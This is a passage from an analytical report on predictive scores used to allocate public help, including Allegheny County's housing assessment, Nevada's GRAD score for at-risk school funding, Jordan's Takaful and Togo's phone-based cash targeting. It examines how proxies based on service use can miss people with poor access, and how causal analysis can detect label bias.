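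The table gives each method's AUC. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. The last column is for a shorter questionnaire that the county uses when someone has too few records.

| Event within 12 months | VI-SPDAT | AHA | Shorter questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric admission | 59% | 71% | 78% |
| Jail booking | 57% | 72% | 70% |
| Four or more emergency visits | 57% | 66% | 74% |
| Shelter stay or outreach contact | 52% | 68% | 55% |

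The AHA is clearly better than the VI-SPDAT at predicting these events. An outside review by Eticas also found that it performed better for every protected group, and the department generally agreed with the reviewers in *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020). But the AHA had an advantage in the comparison because its developers trained it to predict most of these events, just as the care-management score had one when actuaries tested it on cost.

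### Who the housing score misses

Two people who sleep on the street may be equally ill, but one has Medicaid and goes to the emergency room five times in a year, while the other has no insurance, distrusts hospitals and never goes. Only the first counts as a case of harm in the data. Oregon's Medicaid lottery showed how much insurance alone can affect emergency visits. Psychiatric admissions have the same weakness, because the county counts only those that Medicaid paid for. Jail bookings depend on policing, so someone the police leave alone can lose priority for housing.

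The department cannot observe these hospital events for people outside Medicaid, so it trained the two hospital models only on assessments of people enrolled in Medicaid (13,673 of 18,008), according to *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), its methodology report for the update. This keeps the models from learning to treat a missing bill as a sign of good health. It does not help when they score a person outside Medicaid, whose medical history may be largely missing from the inputs.

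The Medicaid group included 82% of the assessments of Black people and 79% of those of white people, but only 16% of those of people of other races (99 of 613). The department was reassured that this group closely resembled the full group, but that is true only of the two largest racial categories, Black and white people. Some of the difference may come from how the county records race, but the hospital models still had very little data on people of other races.

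It is also unclear whether the AHA uses race. The FAQs say it does not, but the methodology report from the same month lists race and ethnicity among 30 demographic inputs the department considered. Of those 30, 29 went into the homelessness model.

The department had good reasons to add homelessness to the score. The earlier version barely predicted it, with an AUC of 54%, and housing programmes do more to prevent homelessness than to prevent a jail booking or a psychiatric crisis. Adding it brings the score closer to need, defined as expected benefit, because people who would otherwise stay homeless have a lot to gain from housing. In a related analysis, the department's *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County*, most shelter residents left on their own within weeks. Housing the people with the highest predicted risk of a long stay would prevent about 2.4 times as many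 shelter days per home as housing the average resident.

In the update, the department also had to account for people the county had already housed. If housing prevents the harms, a model trained on everyone could predict good outcomes for high-risk applicants. The department therefore trained the models only on people who had not received housing, and gave more weight to those who resembled people who had received it.

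The homelessness label counts only people who use shelters or have contact with outreach workers. By this measure, 38% of men and 26% of women were homeless again within a year, so the update moved priority towards men. Women's share fell from 30% to 23% among single adults with the top score, and from 83% to 71% among the families most likely to get housing. The department concludes that the update does not substantially change who gets help, but it cuts single women's share of the top group by almost a quarter. The change is justified if women are more likely than men to find a home on their own, but the records understate women's need if they more often stay with acquaintances or a violent partner to avoid a shelter. The county reserves some beds for victims of domestic violence, which protects part of this group.

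The best evidence for the AHA comes from deaths, which are recorded whether or not a person used any services. In an external validation, people in the top tenth of scores were about twice as likely to die within 12 months as everyone else, which suggests that the score identifies vulnerable people. The county could use the same data to find out whom the score misses, by checking whether low-scoring people with few health records die more often than low-scoring people with many.

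### People with few records

Before the launch, people the county consulted worried about applicants with little history in the database. The department estimates that about 5% of cases have too little data for a score. If the software finds that a person's history goes back less than 90 days before the assessment, staff use a shorter questionnaire. To build it, researchers removed 39 questions that staff did not want to ask, then chose the remaining VI-SPDAT answers that best predicted hospital use and jail.

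The 90-day rule appears to measure how long a person has been in the county's records, not how complete those records are. Someone who entered a shelter four months ago and has not seen a doctor since could pass the check, and the software would then score that person as having no illness, even if they had an untreated one. About 24% of the assessments in the update's training data were of people outside Medicaid, so the share with incomplete health records may be well above 5%.

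The shorter questionnaire can detect some unmet need that a database cannot. For example, it includes a question about whether people avoid or delay asking for help when they are sick. But the answer affects the score only to the extent that it helps predict emergency visits, psychiatric admissions or jail. The questionnaire predicts those events reasonably well, though its figures in the table may not come from the same test as the AHA's. It predicts future homelessness, which makes up half of the AHA score, little better than chance. The county nevertheless treats the two scores as comparable when it ranks applicants.

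Staff can ask for a case conference if a score does not fit what a person has told them. This is the main protection for someone with a long but incomplete record, and it depends on staff noticing the problem.

The county's own staff have maintained the AHA since the 2025 update. Automatic checks now hold back scores when the incoming data or the results are unusual compared with past patterns. These checks can detect a broken data feed, but not a group whose records have always been missing.

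## School attendance and engagement used to count pupils who need help

Nevada gives its public schools extra money for pupils it considers "at risk". Until 2022–23 a pupil counted if the family's income was low enough for free or reduced-price school lunches. Since 2023–24 the state has relied on a score that predicts whether each pupil will graduate on time, based partly on attendance, grades and conduct. According to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state, Nevada was the first to use machine learning this way in its school funding formula. Within a year, the number of pupils for whom schools received at-risk money fell by more than three-quarters.

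The old measure, lunch eligibility, did need replacing. It has widened so much that 82% of Nevada's pupils qualified in 2023–24, so it barely distinguishes one pupil from another. The Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025), which advises on the formula, reports that most other states still define risk mainly by family poverty.

### What goes into the score

Infinite Campus, whose software holds Nevada's pupil records, calculates a "GRAD score" from 50 to 150 for each pupil. A low score means the pupil is less likely to graduate on time. *Nevada Infinite Campus funding and model records*, by the journalist Todd Feathers, cites a state presentation that lists 75 inputs: 14 academic, 6 on attendance, 7 on behaviour, 24 on the stability of home and enrolment, and 24 others.

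The inputs to Nevada's algorithm include grade average, unexcused absences, discipline incidents, the language spoken at home and how often a guardian logs on to the school's portal, according to *Nevada asked AI which students need help. The answer caused an outcry*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* adds lateness, changes of address and immigrant status. The first version also used race, gender and country of birth. The company's founder, Charlie Kratsch, said it removed these "under political pressure" before the 2024–25 school year. The company keeps the weights secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much an absence or a portal log-in counts.

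State law defines an at-risk pupil as one "within the quintile of pupils determined to be most in need" of extra help to graduate, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*. Each October, the department therefore finds the score that marks off the lowest fifth of pupils statewide. The Nevada Independent gives that cut-off as 72. The state pays only the largest supplement for which a pupil qualifies, so a school gets no at-risk money for a low-scoring pupil who is also learning English or in special education.

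### How far the count fell

These figures come from the Nevada Department of Education and, for 2025–26, from *Updates from Enrollment Trends and Weighted Funding Work Groups* (Brown and Tonking, 2026).

| School year | Measure | Pupils identified | Pupils funded | At-risk money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Lunch eligibility | 271,618 | no separate figure | $66.9 million |
| 2023–24 | GRAD score | 97,395 | 63,049 | $197.8 million |
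| 2024–25 | GRAD score | 94,673 | 60,727 | $200.1 million |
| 2025–26 | GRAD score | 95,477 | 50,970 | $168.3 million |

The widely reported fall from more than 270,000 pupils to under 65,000 matches the state's numbers, although Education Week (2024) puts the starting figure at 288,000. But the figure of under 65,000 leaves out at-risk pupils whose schools received a different supplement for them. With those pupils included, the number identified fell by 64% rather than 77%.

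The total money almost tripled, and the amount per funded pupil rose from about $250 to about $3,100. Carson City's count of at-risk pupils fell from 2,561 to 289, yet its at-risk money rose by about a third and paid for a new post at each school. Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, received $165 million instead of $52 million. Only three of the 17 districts lost at-risk money in the first year. Elko and Humboldt lost about 30%, and Churchill lost 13%. Washoe County, which includes Reno, gained at first but lost a third of its new total the following year.

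Some charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, lost much more. Mater Academy of Nevada went from 1,951 at-risk pupils to 45 funded ones, and its funding for them fell from $470,000 to $141,000. Doral Academy's fell from $312,000 to $116,000 and then to $16,000. At Somerset Academy's Stephanie campus, the principal said the score identified nobody, although the school had more than 250 low-income pupils and about a dozen homeless pupils. Another charter leader told the commission that three of his 800 pupils qualified. Each year's funding is based on the previous year's count, and he said all three had already graduated.

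In 2025–26 the number of pupils identified hardly changed, but the number funded fell by 16%. More of the lowest-scoring fifth must therefore have qualified for another supplement. This was the first budget based on scores calculated without race, gender and country of birth. That change may have altered who was in the lowest fifth, but the counts alone are not enough to confirm this. Educate Nevada Now, an advocacy group, says in *HOPE FOR SYSTEMIC SUPPORT FOR AT-RISK STUDENTS REDUCED TO TRIAGE* (2026) that Clark County's district lost $36 million.

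### A narrower definition or a faulty proxy

The new count could leave out a pupil who needs help because Nevada narrowed its definition of need, so that a poor child who will probably graduate no longer qualifies. Or the score could be an access-confounded proxy, meaning that it depends on things such as transport or parents' working hours as well as on need.

The size of the fall shows only that the definition became narrower. Nevada had about 485,000 pupils, and a fifth of that is 97,000, almost exactly the number identified. A perfect measure of need would have produced the same total if it also selected a fifth of pupils. Educate Nevada Now (2024) objected that the formula "essentially worked backwards" from the number of pupils the department wanted to serve.

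The same arithmetic applies to the poorest pupils. Nevada automatically certifies some children for free lunches because their families receive public assistance such as Medicaid or help with food. These "directly certified" pupils made up 42% of enrolment in 2023–24, so the legal limit of a fifth of all pupils could cover at most 48% of them. The score included 36%, according to the Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025). The limit therefore excluded at least 52% of directly certified pupils, and the score's ranking excluded another 12%, whose places went to pupils who were not directly certified. Some of those pupils may have needed help more.

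An access fault in the score would show up in which pupils fall in the lowest fifth. Tanner and colleagues found that 60% of at-risk pupils were at the lowest level in the state's English test, compared with 26% of other pupils. The score also identified 54% of children in foster care as at risk, against 20% of all pupils. It clearly finds many struggling children, but this is a weak test of the ranking because school performance is one of the inputs, and Tanner and colleagues assume, without testing, that the score predicts graduation accurately. They also report that the score identified 46% of Black pupils and 9% of white pupils when race was still an input.

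In March 2024 Feathers asked the department for records of the model's accuracy, overall and for different groups. In its replies, the department described his request as one for contracts and similar agreements. There appears to be no published comparison of pupils who have the same score but different access to school.

The evidence therefore supports the narrower definition as the cause of the fall in numbers. An access fault is plausible but unproven.

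### What an absence records

Missed school days, like missed clinic appointments, may reflect transport problems or illness. Suppose two pupils are equally far behind and need the same tutoring. One lives beside the school and misses 10 days, while the other depends on an unreliable bus and misses 20. A score that starts at 90 and loses a point for each absence gives them 80 and 70. If the school receives money only for pupils who score below 72, it receives money for the second pupil but not the first.

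Poor access hid need in the care-management score, but here it can attract funding. A pupil from a poor family loses out if her family still gets her to school every day. Paul Johnson, a member of the funding commission, made a similar point about pupils who have depression or harm themselves, because they may still do well academically.

Portal log-ins are harder to interpret. A parent may not log in because she has no internet connection, reads little English or works nights, or because her child is doing fine. If the model treats few log-ins as a sign of risk, it will direct money to some families with poor access, but also to families whose children are doing fine.

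The model may correct some of these errors because its label is graduation rather than a count of services used. Infinite Campus says, for example, that five consecutive absences might matter less for a younger pupil with excellent grades than for a tenth-grader who is failing.

Graduation has a different weakness as a label, because it depends on the help pupils already receive. Mater Academy often offers tutoring after school and sends food home on Fridays with children whose families cannot afford groceries. Its executive director, Renee Fairless, said she was being "punished" for this work. Suppose 60% of a school's pupils would graduate without such help and 85% do so with it. A model trained on past pupils learns the 85% rate, and the state may then withdraw the money that paid for the help.

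Pupils can also lose their funding as they improve. Between 2022–23 and 2023–24, 27% of the pupils who qualified for at-risk money stopped qualifying because their scores changed. Under direct certification, 12% would have stopped qualifying because their certification status changed. Some of the 27% may no longer have needed help, but others may have been doing better because of it.

The pupils least likely to graduate are also not necessarily those who would benefit most from help. Tanner and colleagues compared Clark County schools just below and just above the threshold for the state's lowest rating, which brings extra support. The rating raised maths scores by 0.33 standard deviations among all pupils and by 0.20 among at-risk pupils. In English the gains were 0.29 and 0.08, but the gain of 0.08 was too small to distinguish from chance. These results are a reason to measure benefit directly,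 although at-risk pupils may have gained less because they were already getting other help, and the support that comes with the rating is separate from at-risk funding.

### Nevada's response

Megan Peterson, a deputy superintendent in the education department, defended the focus on graduation as the school system's first goal. Nevada's leaders also pointed out that overall funding had not fallen. Kratsch said his company supplies accurate data and leaves states "to decide what to do with that". This is a fair answer to complaints about the number of pupils, which the law fixed, but it does not tell a district why a particular child failed to qualify. Carson City's superintendent, Andrew Feuling, called the system a "black box" even though his district had gained money.

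In March 2024 the commission voted to remove the one-fifth limit from the law and let the State Board of Education set the number of pupils. A 2025 bill initially did so. According to testimony in the Nevada State Board of Education's *"At-Risk" Subcommittee Meeting* (2025), lawmakers then restored the limit because the budget had already fixed the supplement for each pupil, and adding pupils would have reduced it.

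That subcommittee, which includes Feuling, has been modelling a definition based on direct certification and low test scores. Schools could check such a definition themselves, although pupils in some grades do not take the tests. Direct certification is also a record of service use, so a poor family that does not apply for assistance, perhaps because of a language barrier or fear of the authorities, will not appear in it.

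The commission has also asked for an index that imitates the GRAD score with fewer inputs, and has backed paying more than one supplement for the same pupil if the state provides more money. Paying every supplement would raise the number of funded at-risk pupils by 87%. But in May 2026 removing the one-fifth limit was still only a potential bill topic (Nevada Commission on School Funding, *Bill Draft Request*, 2026). In April, the commission's working group on at-risk pupils was still waiting for data on what the money had achieved (Nevada Commission on School Funding, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

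### Wisconsin's warnings about dropouts

Wisconsin has used a similar prediction for longer, but to alert schools rather than distribute money. Its Dropout Early Warning System estimates each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating on time from attendance, test scores, discipline, family income, race and other records. In 2023 The Markup reported in *False Alarm* that nearly three-quarters of the system's predictions that a pupil would not graduate on time were wrong. An internal state analysis had found that the rate of false alarms was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils. A false alarm in Wisconsin could lead teachers to expect less of a pupil, whereas in Nevada it brings the school extra money.

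*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly ten years of the system's data and found that the system ranked pupils accurately by risk. This is compatible with The Markup's finding. Most pupils in Wisconsin graduate on time, so a pupil with a one-in-four chance of not doing so is at much higher risk than average, even though alarms about such pupils will usually be false.

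Accurate ranking did not clearly help pupils. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and below the cut-offs between risk labels. They estimated that the system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but could not rule out that it had no effect.

They also argue that schools may not need individual scores to target help. A simple method that used only information about pupils' surroundings, such as their school and district, could target help just as efficiently, even if the individual predictions are highly accurate and the help works. Such a method would not penalise a poor child for good attendance.

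Funding selected schools might be less effective in Nevada, depending on how the state chose them. About a third of pupils in the lowest-rated schools counted as at risk in 2023–24, compared with 4% in the highest-rated. But the lowest-rated schools had only 39% of all at-risk pupils, so a formula that funded only those schools would miss most of the children the state now identifies as at risk.

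## Household consumption and phone use used to target cash aid

Nevada can treat a family's enrolment in public assistance as a sign of poverty, but a government deciding who should get assistance in the first place needs other evidence. In many poorer countries, most people work informally or live on what they grow, so the government has no record of what they earn. It may also lack a recent census. Only half of the poorest countries had completed one in the previous ten years, according to *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022).

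Governments estimate poverty from things they can observe, such as a family's house, car, electricity use or phone calls. All of these also depend on factors other than poverty.

### Fitting a proxy means test

A means test checks a household's income. A *proxy means test* predicts how well off a household is from traits that are easier to check. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use one, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) lists housing quality, education and asset ownership as typical traits. The test usually predicts consumption, which is the value of everything a household uses, including food it grows itself.

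Analysts first measure consumption in a sample. Togo's national survey of 2018–19 asked 6,171 households about more than 200 food and other items, in interviews of about three hours. The analysts then run a regression to find which traits go with high or low consumption. Applicants only have to report the traits, and the programme helps those with the lowest predictions. An invented formula might be

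predicted monthly consumption per person = $60 + $20 if the walls are brick + $25 if there is a fridge − $5 per child

(Real tests usually predict the logarithm of consumption, so each trait changes the prediction by a percentage.) The test predicts consumption of $95 for a widow with two children who inherited a brick house and an old fridge, even if she consumes only $50. It predicts $50 for a family with two children, tin walls and no fridge, even if they consume $70. With a cut-off of $60, the programme helps the family and rejects the widow.

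Household consumption is a fairly sound label, because surveyors can measure it whether or not a family has ever used a public service. The main risks come from the inputs and from some people never getting a score.

Individual errors can be large. Aiken and colleagues built a test from 12 traits that explained 48% of the variation in consumption across Togo, but a version for rural areas explained only 17%. Predictions from such models bunch around the average. If a household consumes half the typical amount, a model that explains 48% of the variation will, on average, predict about 72% of the typical amount, and one that explains 17% will predict about 89%. Bunching alone does not change who ranks lowest, but it matters when the prediction sets how much someone pays.

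Kenya uses a proxy means test to set health insurance premiums. In 2026 Lighthouse Reports, working with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian, obtained the training data and rebuilt the model. According to iAfrica, the audit found that the model appears to overcharge more than half of poor households and to underestimate the incomes of wealthier ones. Income estimates bunched toward the average would produce this pattern. Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues report that the government launched the algorithm despite consultants' warnings that it was essentially unfixable.

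The health authority replied that it assesses 92% of informal-sector households at 850 shillings a month or less, according to Citizen Digital's *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*. A household that should pay 300 shillings is still overcharged if it is assessed at 850, so the reply does not answer the criticism.

### Electricity, water and cars in Jordan

Jordan launched Takaful, a cash transfer programme, in 2019 with help from World Bank loans. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, according to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023). The National Aid Fund, which runs the programme, first removes households that fail basic conditions, such as living below the official poverty line. It then estimates the income and wealth of the rest from 57 indicators, using a method modelled on the proxy means test,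 and ranks them. The fund fills the places starting with the households it ranks poorest, which receive 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month.

The indicators include illness, family size, location, housing, cars and livestock. Applicants also give their meter numbers so the fund can get their electricity and water use from the utilities. Other things being equal, a household that uses more is less likely to qualify, because the fund takes higher use as a possible sign of higher income.

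That may well be true on average, but a meter reading also depends on the building, the appliances and who else shares the meter. Human Rights Watch cites a 2020 study in Amman in which almost 75% of the low- to middle-income households surveyed lived in poorly insulated flats, which cost more to heat. Poor families may also keep old appliances that use a lot of power. One applicant told the organisation that some households share a meter, and another said his electricity bills were in his landlord's name.

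The fund keeps its weights secret, but an invented one shows the effect. Suppose the formula adds 10 dinars to a household's estimated monthly income for every 50 kWh on its meter, and that these four households are equally poor:

| Household | Meter reading | Added to estimated income |
|---|---|---|
| Well-insulated flat | 300 kWh | 60 dinars |
| Poorly insulated flat with an old fridge | 550 kWh | 110 dinars |
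| Flat that shares a meter with a neighbour | 600 kWh | 120 dinars |
| Home cut off for unpaid bills | 0 kWh | none |

The fund would rank the household with no power as the poorest and the one that shares a meter as the best off. A low reading can mean that a family cannot pay or has no connection, and the formula then correctly ranks the family as poorer. But it can also mean that the family could afford equipment that saves energy. According to Jordan's own strategy, under 4% of people in the poorest tenth can afford items such as solar water heaters, so this equipment mostly makes better-off households look poorer.

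A meter also can't show where the money for a bill came from. A tailor in Amman who lost his support from the fund had borrowed 12,000 dinars to pay for electricity, rent and other basics. A day labourer who had lost his Takaful payments said his power had been cut off and that he had connected himself illegally.

Poor water supply can also count against a household through car ownership. In Burbaita, a village in the south, residents use old cars to fetch water from the valley. No meter records this water, but having the car can lower their chance of a payment. One resident, whose family lost its payments in 2022, said that "the car destroyed us". A local activist had six or seven of his neighbours' cars registered in his name, so the registry is now wrong about both him and them.

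The application form also creates errors. Applicants said the website rejected anyone who reported expenses above their income. One man who had lost his job falsely reported an income of 300 dinars to get past the error message. If an applicant reports more income than the formula estimates, the fund uses the reported figure, so his answer could have lowered his priority.

These accounts show how the formula can wrongly assess a household, but not how often this happens. Human Rights Watch interviewed 36 Takaful applicants or families, and nine more people who had applied for support but did not specify the programme. Nearly everyone it asked about electricity used 500 to 600 kWh a month, compared with a median of 300 kWh, but larger families use more power and the formula separately counts their size in their favour. Nobody outside the fund can tell whether electricity use decided any particular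 case.

### What the fund and the World Bank replied

The fund answered that electricity and water are only part of one indicator, housing, and that no indicator excludes a household by itself. The exceptions are a car less than five years old and a business worth at least 3,000 dinars. About 25% of recipients own a car. A high bill does not mean automatic rejection, but with more than three applicants for each place, a small drop in the ranking can be enough for a household to miss out.

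The fund also visits homes to check and correct its data. A visit could reveal a shared meter or a leaking roof, but some visits seem to have tested whether people looked poor. During a video visit, an interviewer asked one couple to show "something messy". People can also appeal, but the fund received about 100,000 appeals from January to October 2022 and had 107 employees for the whole programme.

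The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's "most redistributive and cost-effective" programmes against poverty. According to a government description, the method approximated poverty well in a Bank simulation that used household survey data. The fund then changed some variables, including the asset thresholds, so the simulation did not test the exact formula in use. The Bank said in 2023 that it was helping to refine the algorithm and expected to disclose an evaluation that July. Human Rights Watch asked for the weights and the exclusion error rate to be published.

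Human Rights Watch also wants Jordan to replace the ranking with benefits for all children, disabled people and older people. By one estimate, a modest package would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, less than 1% of GDP. The disagreement over targeting is largely about whether the budget can grow. In simulations for Togo with a fixed budget, Aiken and colleagues found that every targeting method they compared could produce more total welfare than an equal payment to everyone, if the programme chose a suitable number of recipients. Human Rights Watch points to arguments that governments can raise more money.

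### Phone records in Togo

Togo had no registry of poor households when it launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020. At first the government used voter records to identify and pay informal workers around the capital. Later that year, it worked with the charity GiveDirectly to extend Novissi to the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, or small districts, which it chose using satellite images. It had enough money for about 29% of the people who registered there, and used phone records to pick the poorest.

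In September 2020, before these payments began, researchers surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers about their assets, households and well-being. They could not measure consumption by phone, so they calculated a proxy means test score for each person. They matched each person's answers to their phone records, which showed the times, lengths and locations of calls, the number of contacts, and the use of mobile data and mobile money. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the survey score from hundreds of statistics drawn from these records, and used it to score other subscribers.

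Aiken and colleagues compared this method with others by exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29% that a method misses. For the rural programme, "poorest" means lowest on the proxy means test. The nationwide figures come from a simulation using consumption data from the 2018–19 survey.

| Method | Missed in the rural programme | Missed nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
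| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest prefectures (large districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers first | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test | not comparable | 37% |

The phone model was the best option in the rural programme, though it missed more than half of the poorest people. Nationwide, a rule that put farm workers first did slightly better. A proxy means test did better still, but Togo did not have the data to run one.

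The survey gave the designers a measure of poverty that did not come from phone use. Without it, they might have assumed that people who spend little on calls are poor, a rule that was barely better than random selection in the rural programme. Training on the survey reduced the exclusion error from 68% to 53%.

It protected less well against errors in the survey score. In the rural programme, that score was both the model's training label and the standard for judging it. If the score overestimated the consumption of a certain kind of family, the model would learn the same mistake and the test would count it as correct. The nationwide simulation is a partial check because it used measured consumption. In that simulation, the phone model's advantage over choosing the poorest cantons shrank from 14 points to two.

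### People without a phone or a record

The survey reached only people with phones, and so did the payments, which the government sent as mobile money. In 2018–19, 85% of households had at least one phone, but only 65% of the adults interviewed owned one. In rural areas, 71% of men and 33% of women owned one. Ownership had probably risen by late 2020.

Several people could register through one phone if each had a SIM card and a voter ID. But the model could score only SIM cards that had been used to make a call or send a text between March and September, and 27% of registrations had no matching record. Some people had probably bought a SIM card to register, while others used a spare one. People who shared a phone could therefore register but might not get a score.

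Novissi also missed people who did not complete registration. About 40% of eligible people tried to register. Of everyone who tried, 72% eventually succeeded, and the average registration took four attempts. These losses overlap, so multiplying them would not show how many poor people the program missed.

The missing households also tended to be poorer. In the 2018–19 survey, households that gave a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 per person a day, compared with $1.75 for those that gave none. Some households that gave no number may have had a phone but declined to share it.

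Aiken and colleagues compared results across groups defined by gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, number of children and marital status. For each group, they compared the share the model would select with the share who were actually among the poorest, and checked whether the model consistently ranked the group too high or too low. They found only small differences between groups for the phone model and larger ones for the geographic methods. The phone model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men.

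This is good evidence about the model's ranking of people with phone records. But the audit used only the 4,171 of 6,171 households that the team could match to phone records, and looked at the head of each household. It could not count the exclusion of a rural woman without a phone as an error. The audit also did not group people by region, and *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) found that the accuracy of phone-based predictions varied between Togo's regions.

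### Old data and simpler rules

Models that predict poverty from phone records become less accurate as people change how they use their phones, replace their SIM cards or become poorer. When Aiken and colleagues used a model and phone records that were roughly 18 months old, the share of selected people who were among the poorest fell by 10–14%. This drop was nearly as large as the model's advantage over geographic targeting. About 21% of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019, so their owners would have had no score.

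Proxy means tests also become less accurate as the survey behind them ages, and their errors can be large. In September 2026, Indonesia's statistics office acknowledged a 23% error rate in its model of household expenditure (Khalisha, 2026, *Social aid exclusion errors spur call for bigger data registry budget*).

In Afghanistan, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022) found that phone records identified the very poorest households nearly as accurately as survey measures of consumption and wealth (*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*). A larger test in Bangladesh by Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) was less favourable for phone data (*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*). They measured the consumption of 5,006 households and tested how well each method found the poorest 21%.

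| Method | Share of the poorest found |
|---|---|
| Proxy means test with 45 traits | 52% |
| Scorecard of ten questions | 42% |
| Phone records with machine learning | 32% |
| Neighbours' private ratings | 31% |
| Community meeting | 26% |
| Poorest areas | 24% |
| Random choice | 21% |

Ten questions on topics such as schooling, walls and toilets worked better than 1,578 statistics from phone records. The low score for community meetings is harder to interpret, because participants were more likely to choose widows and widowers and may have been judging hardship that consumption does not measure.

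The Bangladesh simulation ranked households without phone records last for aid, as if they were the least poor. Missing phones don't explain the weak result there, because only 4% of households had no phone and they were slightly better off on average than the rest. The same rule would do more harm in Togo, where households without a phone number were poorer. Pritadrajati (2026), in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, makes the general point that average accuracy can rise while a programme keeps missing the same households.

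She also warns that people may change their behaviour when a record affects their eligibility. In Indonesia, formal employment fell by around 8% in the year after later rounds of cash transfers, mainly because fewer recipients moved into formal jobs. Recipients may have feared that a visible wage would disqualify them from future help. As with the re-registered cars in Burbaita, such changes in behaviour can make a record a worse guide to poverty than it was when analysts fitted the model.

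The best argument for phone records is their low cost. Suppose a programme has $1 million and must screen 100,000 households. A survey costing $5 per household would use half the budget. With the accuracy found in Bangladesh, 52% of the remaining $500,000, or $260,000, would reach the poorest fifth. If phone screening cost nothing, 32% of the full $1 million, or $320,000, would reach them. With a budget of $3 million, the survey would get more money to them, $1.3 million compared with $960,000. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone-based targeting would do the most good in up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

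## Causal analysis before deployment

The designers of Togo's cash programme could compare phone records with a poverty survey. Many agencies have only their own service records when they build a system, and no analysis of that data alone can show how well the records measure need.

Suppose, as in the first worked example, that each unit of need calls for $1,000 of care, and that two towns have the same number of people:

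| | Northtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Need in the healthier half | 2 | 3 |
| Need in the sicker half | 6 | 9 |
| Share of needed care received | 90% | 60% |
| Spending in the healthier half | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Spending in the sicker half | $5,400 | $5,400 |

An analyst with only the spending data sees the same two amounts, in the same proportions, in both towns. Any calculation from those data, whether a simple average or a machine-learning model, gives the same answer for both. That answer must be wrong for at least one town, because people in Southtown need 50% more care. More records of service use would not help if poor access reduced them in the same proportion. Statisticians call this a failure of *identification*, meaning that the data fit more than one value of the quantity they want to know.

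The analyst therefore has to add something from outside the records, such as knowledge of how the records arise or a figure from another source. Each addition rests on an assumption, and some assumptions are much easier to check than others.

### Asking what causes each record

A causal diagram is the easiest check to add because it requires no new data. For every label and input, the developer asks whether access to care is one of its causes. Access affects total medical cost, because a patient has to reach a doctor before there is a bill. Poor access can also raise a patient's blood sugar by delaying treatment, but the higher reading is correct because the patient really is sicker. The problem is that a patient who never has the test has no reading.

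Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, turn this question into an exact test. When need is a cause of the proxy, the proxy is unbiased if it is unrelated to group among people with equal need. Every path from group to proxy in the diagram must therefore run through need. Blood sugar meets this condition if everyone has it measured. Spending does not, because distance and mistrust connect group to spending by a path that bypasses need.

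Mhasawade and colleagues show what can go wrong if a developer skips this step. Using synthetic data from the care-management audit, they trained a model to predict spending without using race, and found that white patients had higher spending than Black patients with the same score. (The audit found a small difference in the other direction, so this model only approximates the commercial one.) A developer who took spending as the target would want to correct the difference by adding race to the inputs. Adding race made spending equal at the 55th percentile, where the hospital in the audit began asking doctors about patients. But it widened the gap in chronic conditions, so Black patients were even sicker than white patients with the same score.

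The same analysis helps interpret a second measure. If an unbiased second measure differs between groups at the same score, need differs too. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a noisy measure can miss a real gap. In a simulation, the gap between groups looked smaller on a noisy second measure than on a precise one.

A model's inputs should also be checked for whether they measure access or need. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* treats arrival by ambulance as a possible sign of access to care. A patient may call an ambulance because she is very ill or because she has no other way to get there, so the causal diagram should have arrows to ambulance arrival from both severity of illness and lack of other transport.

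Causal analysis can also improve a label before anyone trains a model. The label for the homelessness model in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* counts use of homelessness services over 12 months, which always include a winter. Most homeless people in Allegheny County use a shelter or similar service at some point, particularly in winter. The same label would probably miss far more homeless people in a warm city.

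The weakness of a diagram is that somebody has to know enough to draw it. Mhasawade and colleagues say it is an open question how to recognise a biased proxy without that knowledge. Their method also needs at least one unbiased proxy for comparison. In their test they used the number of chronic conditions, but that number depends on diagnosis and therefore partly on access.

Software that searches for suspicious labels cannot replace causal analysis. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested such an audit on images of faces by shrinking the labelled regions for one group. As the corruption rose from 0% to 25% and then 50%, the share of that group's labels flagged as possible errors rose from 3.1% to 9.3% and 15.0%, while the other group's share stayed at about 3%. At complete corruption the signal weakened. Such audits become less sensitive when the model learns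 the systematic error as if it were correct. Records of service use are likely to be closer to complete corruption, because poor access can affect almost every record a group has.

### When to leave an input out

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding an input can make a model's predictions worse when the label is a proxy for the target. Developers often include every input they have because they assume that extra information can only help. The paper's rule is to leave out an input if, among people who are alike in the other inputs, its correlations with the label and the target have opposite signs.

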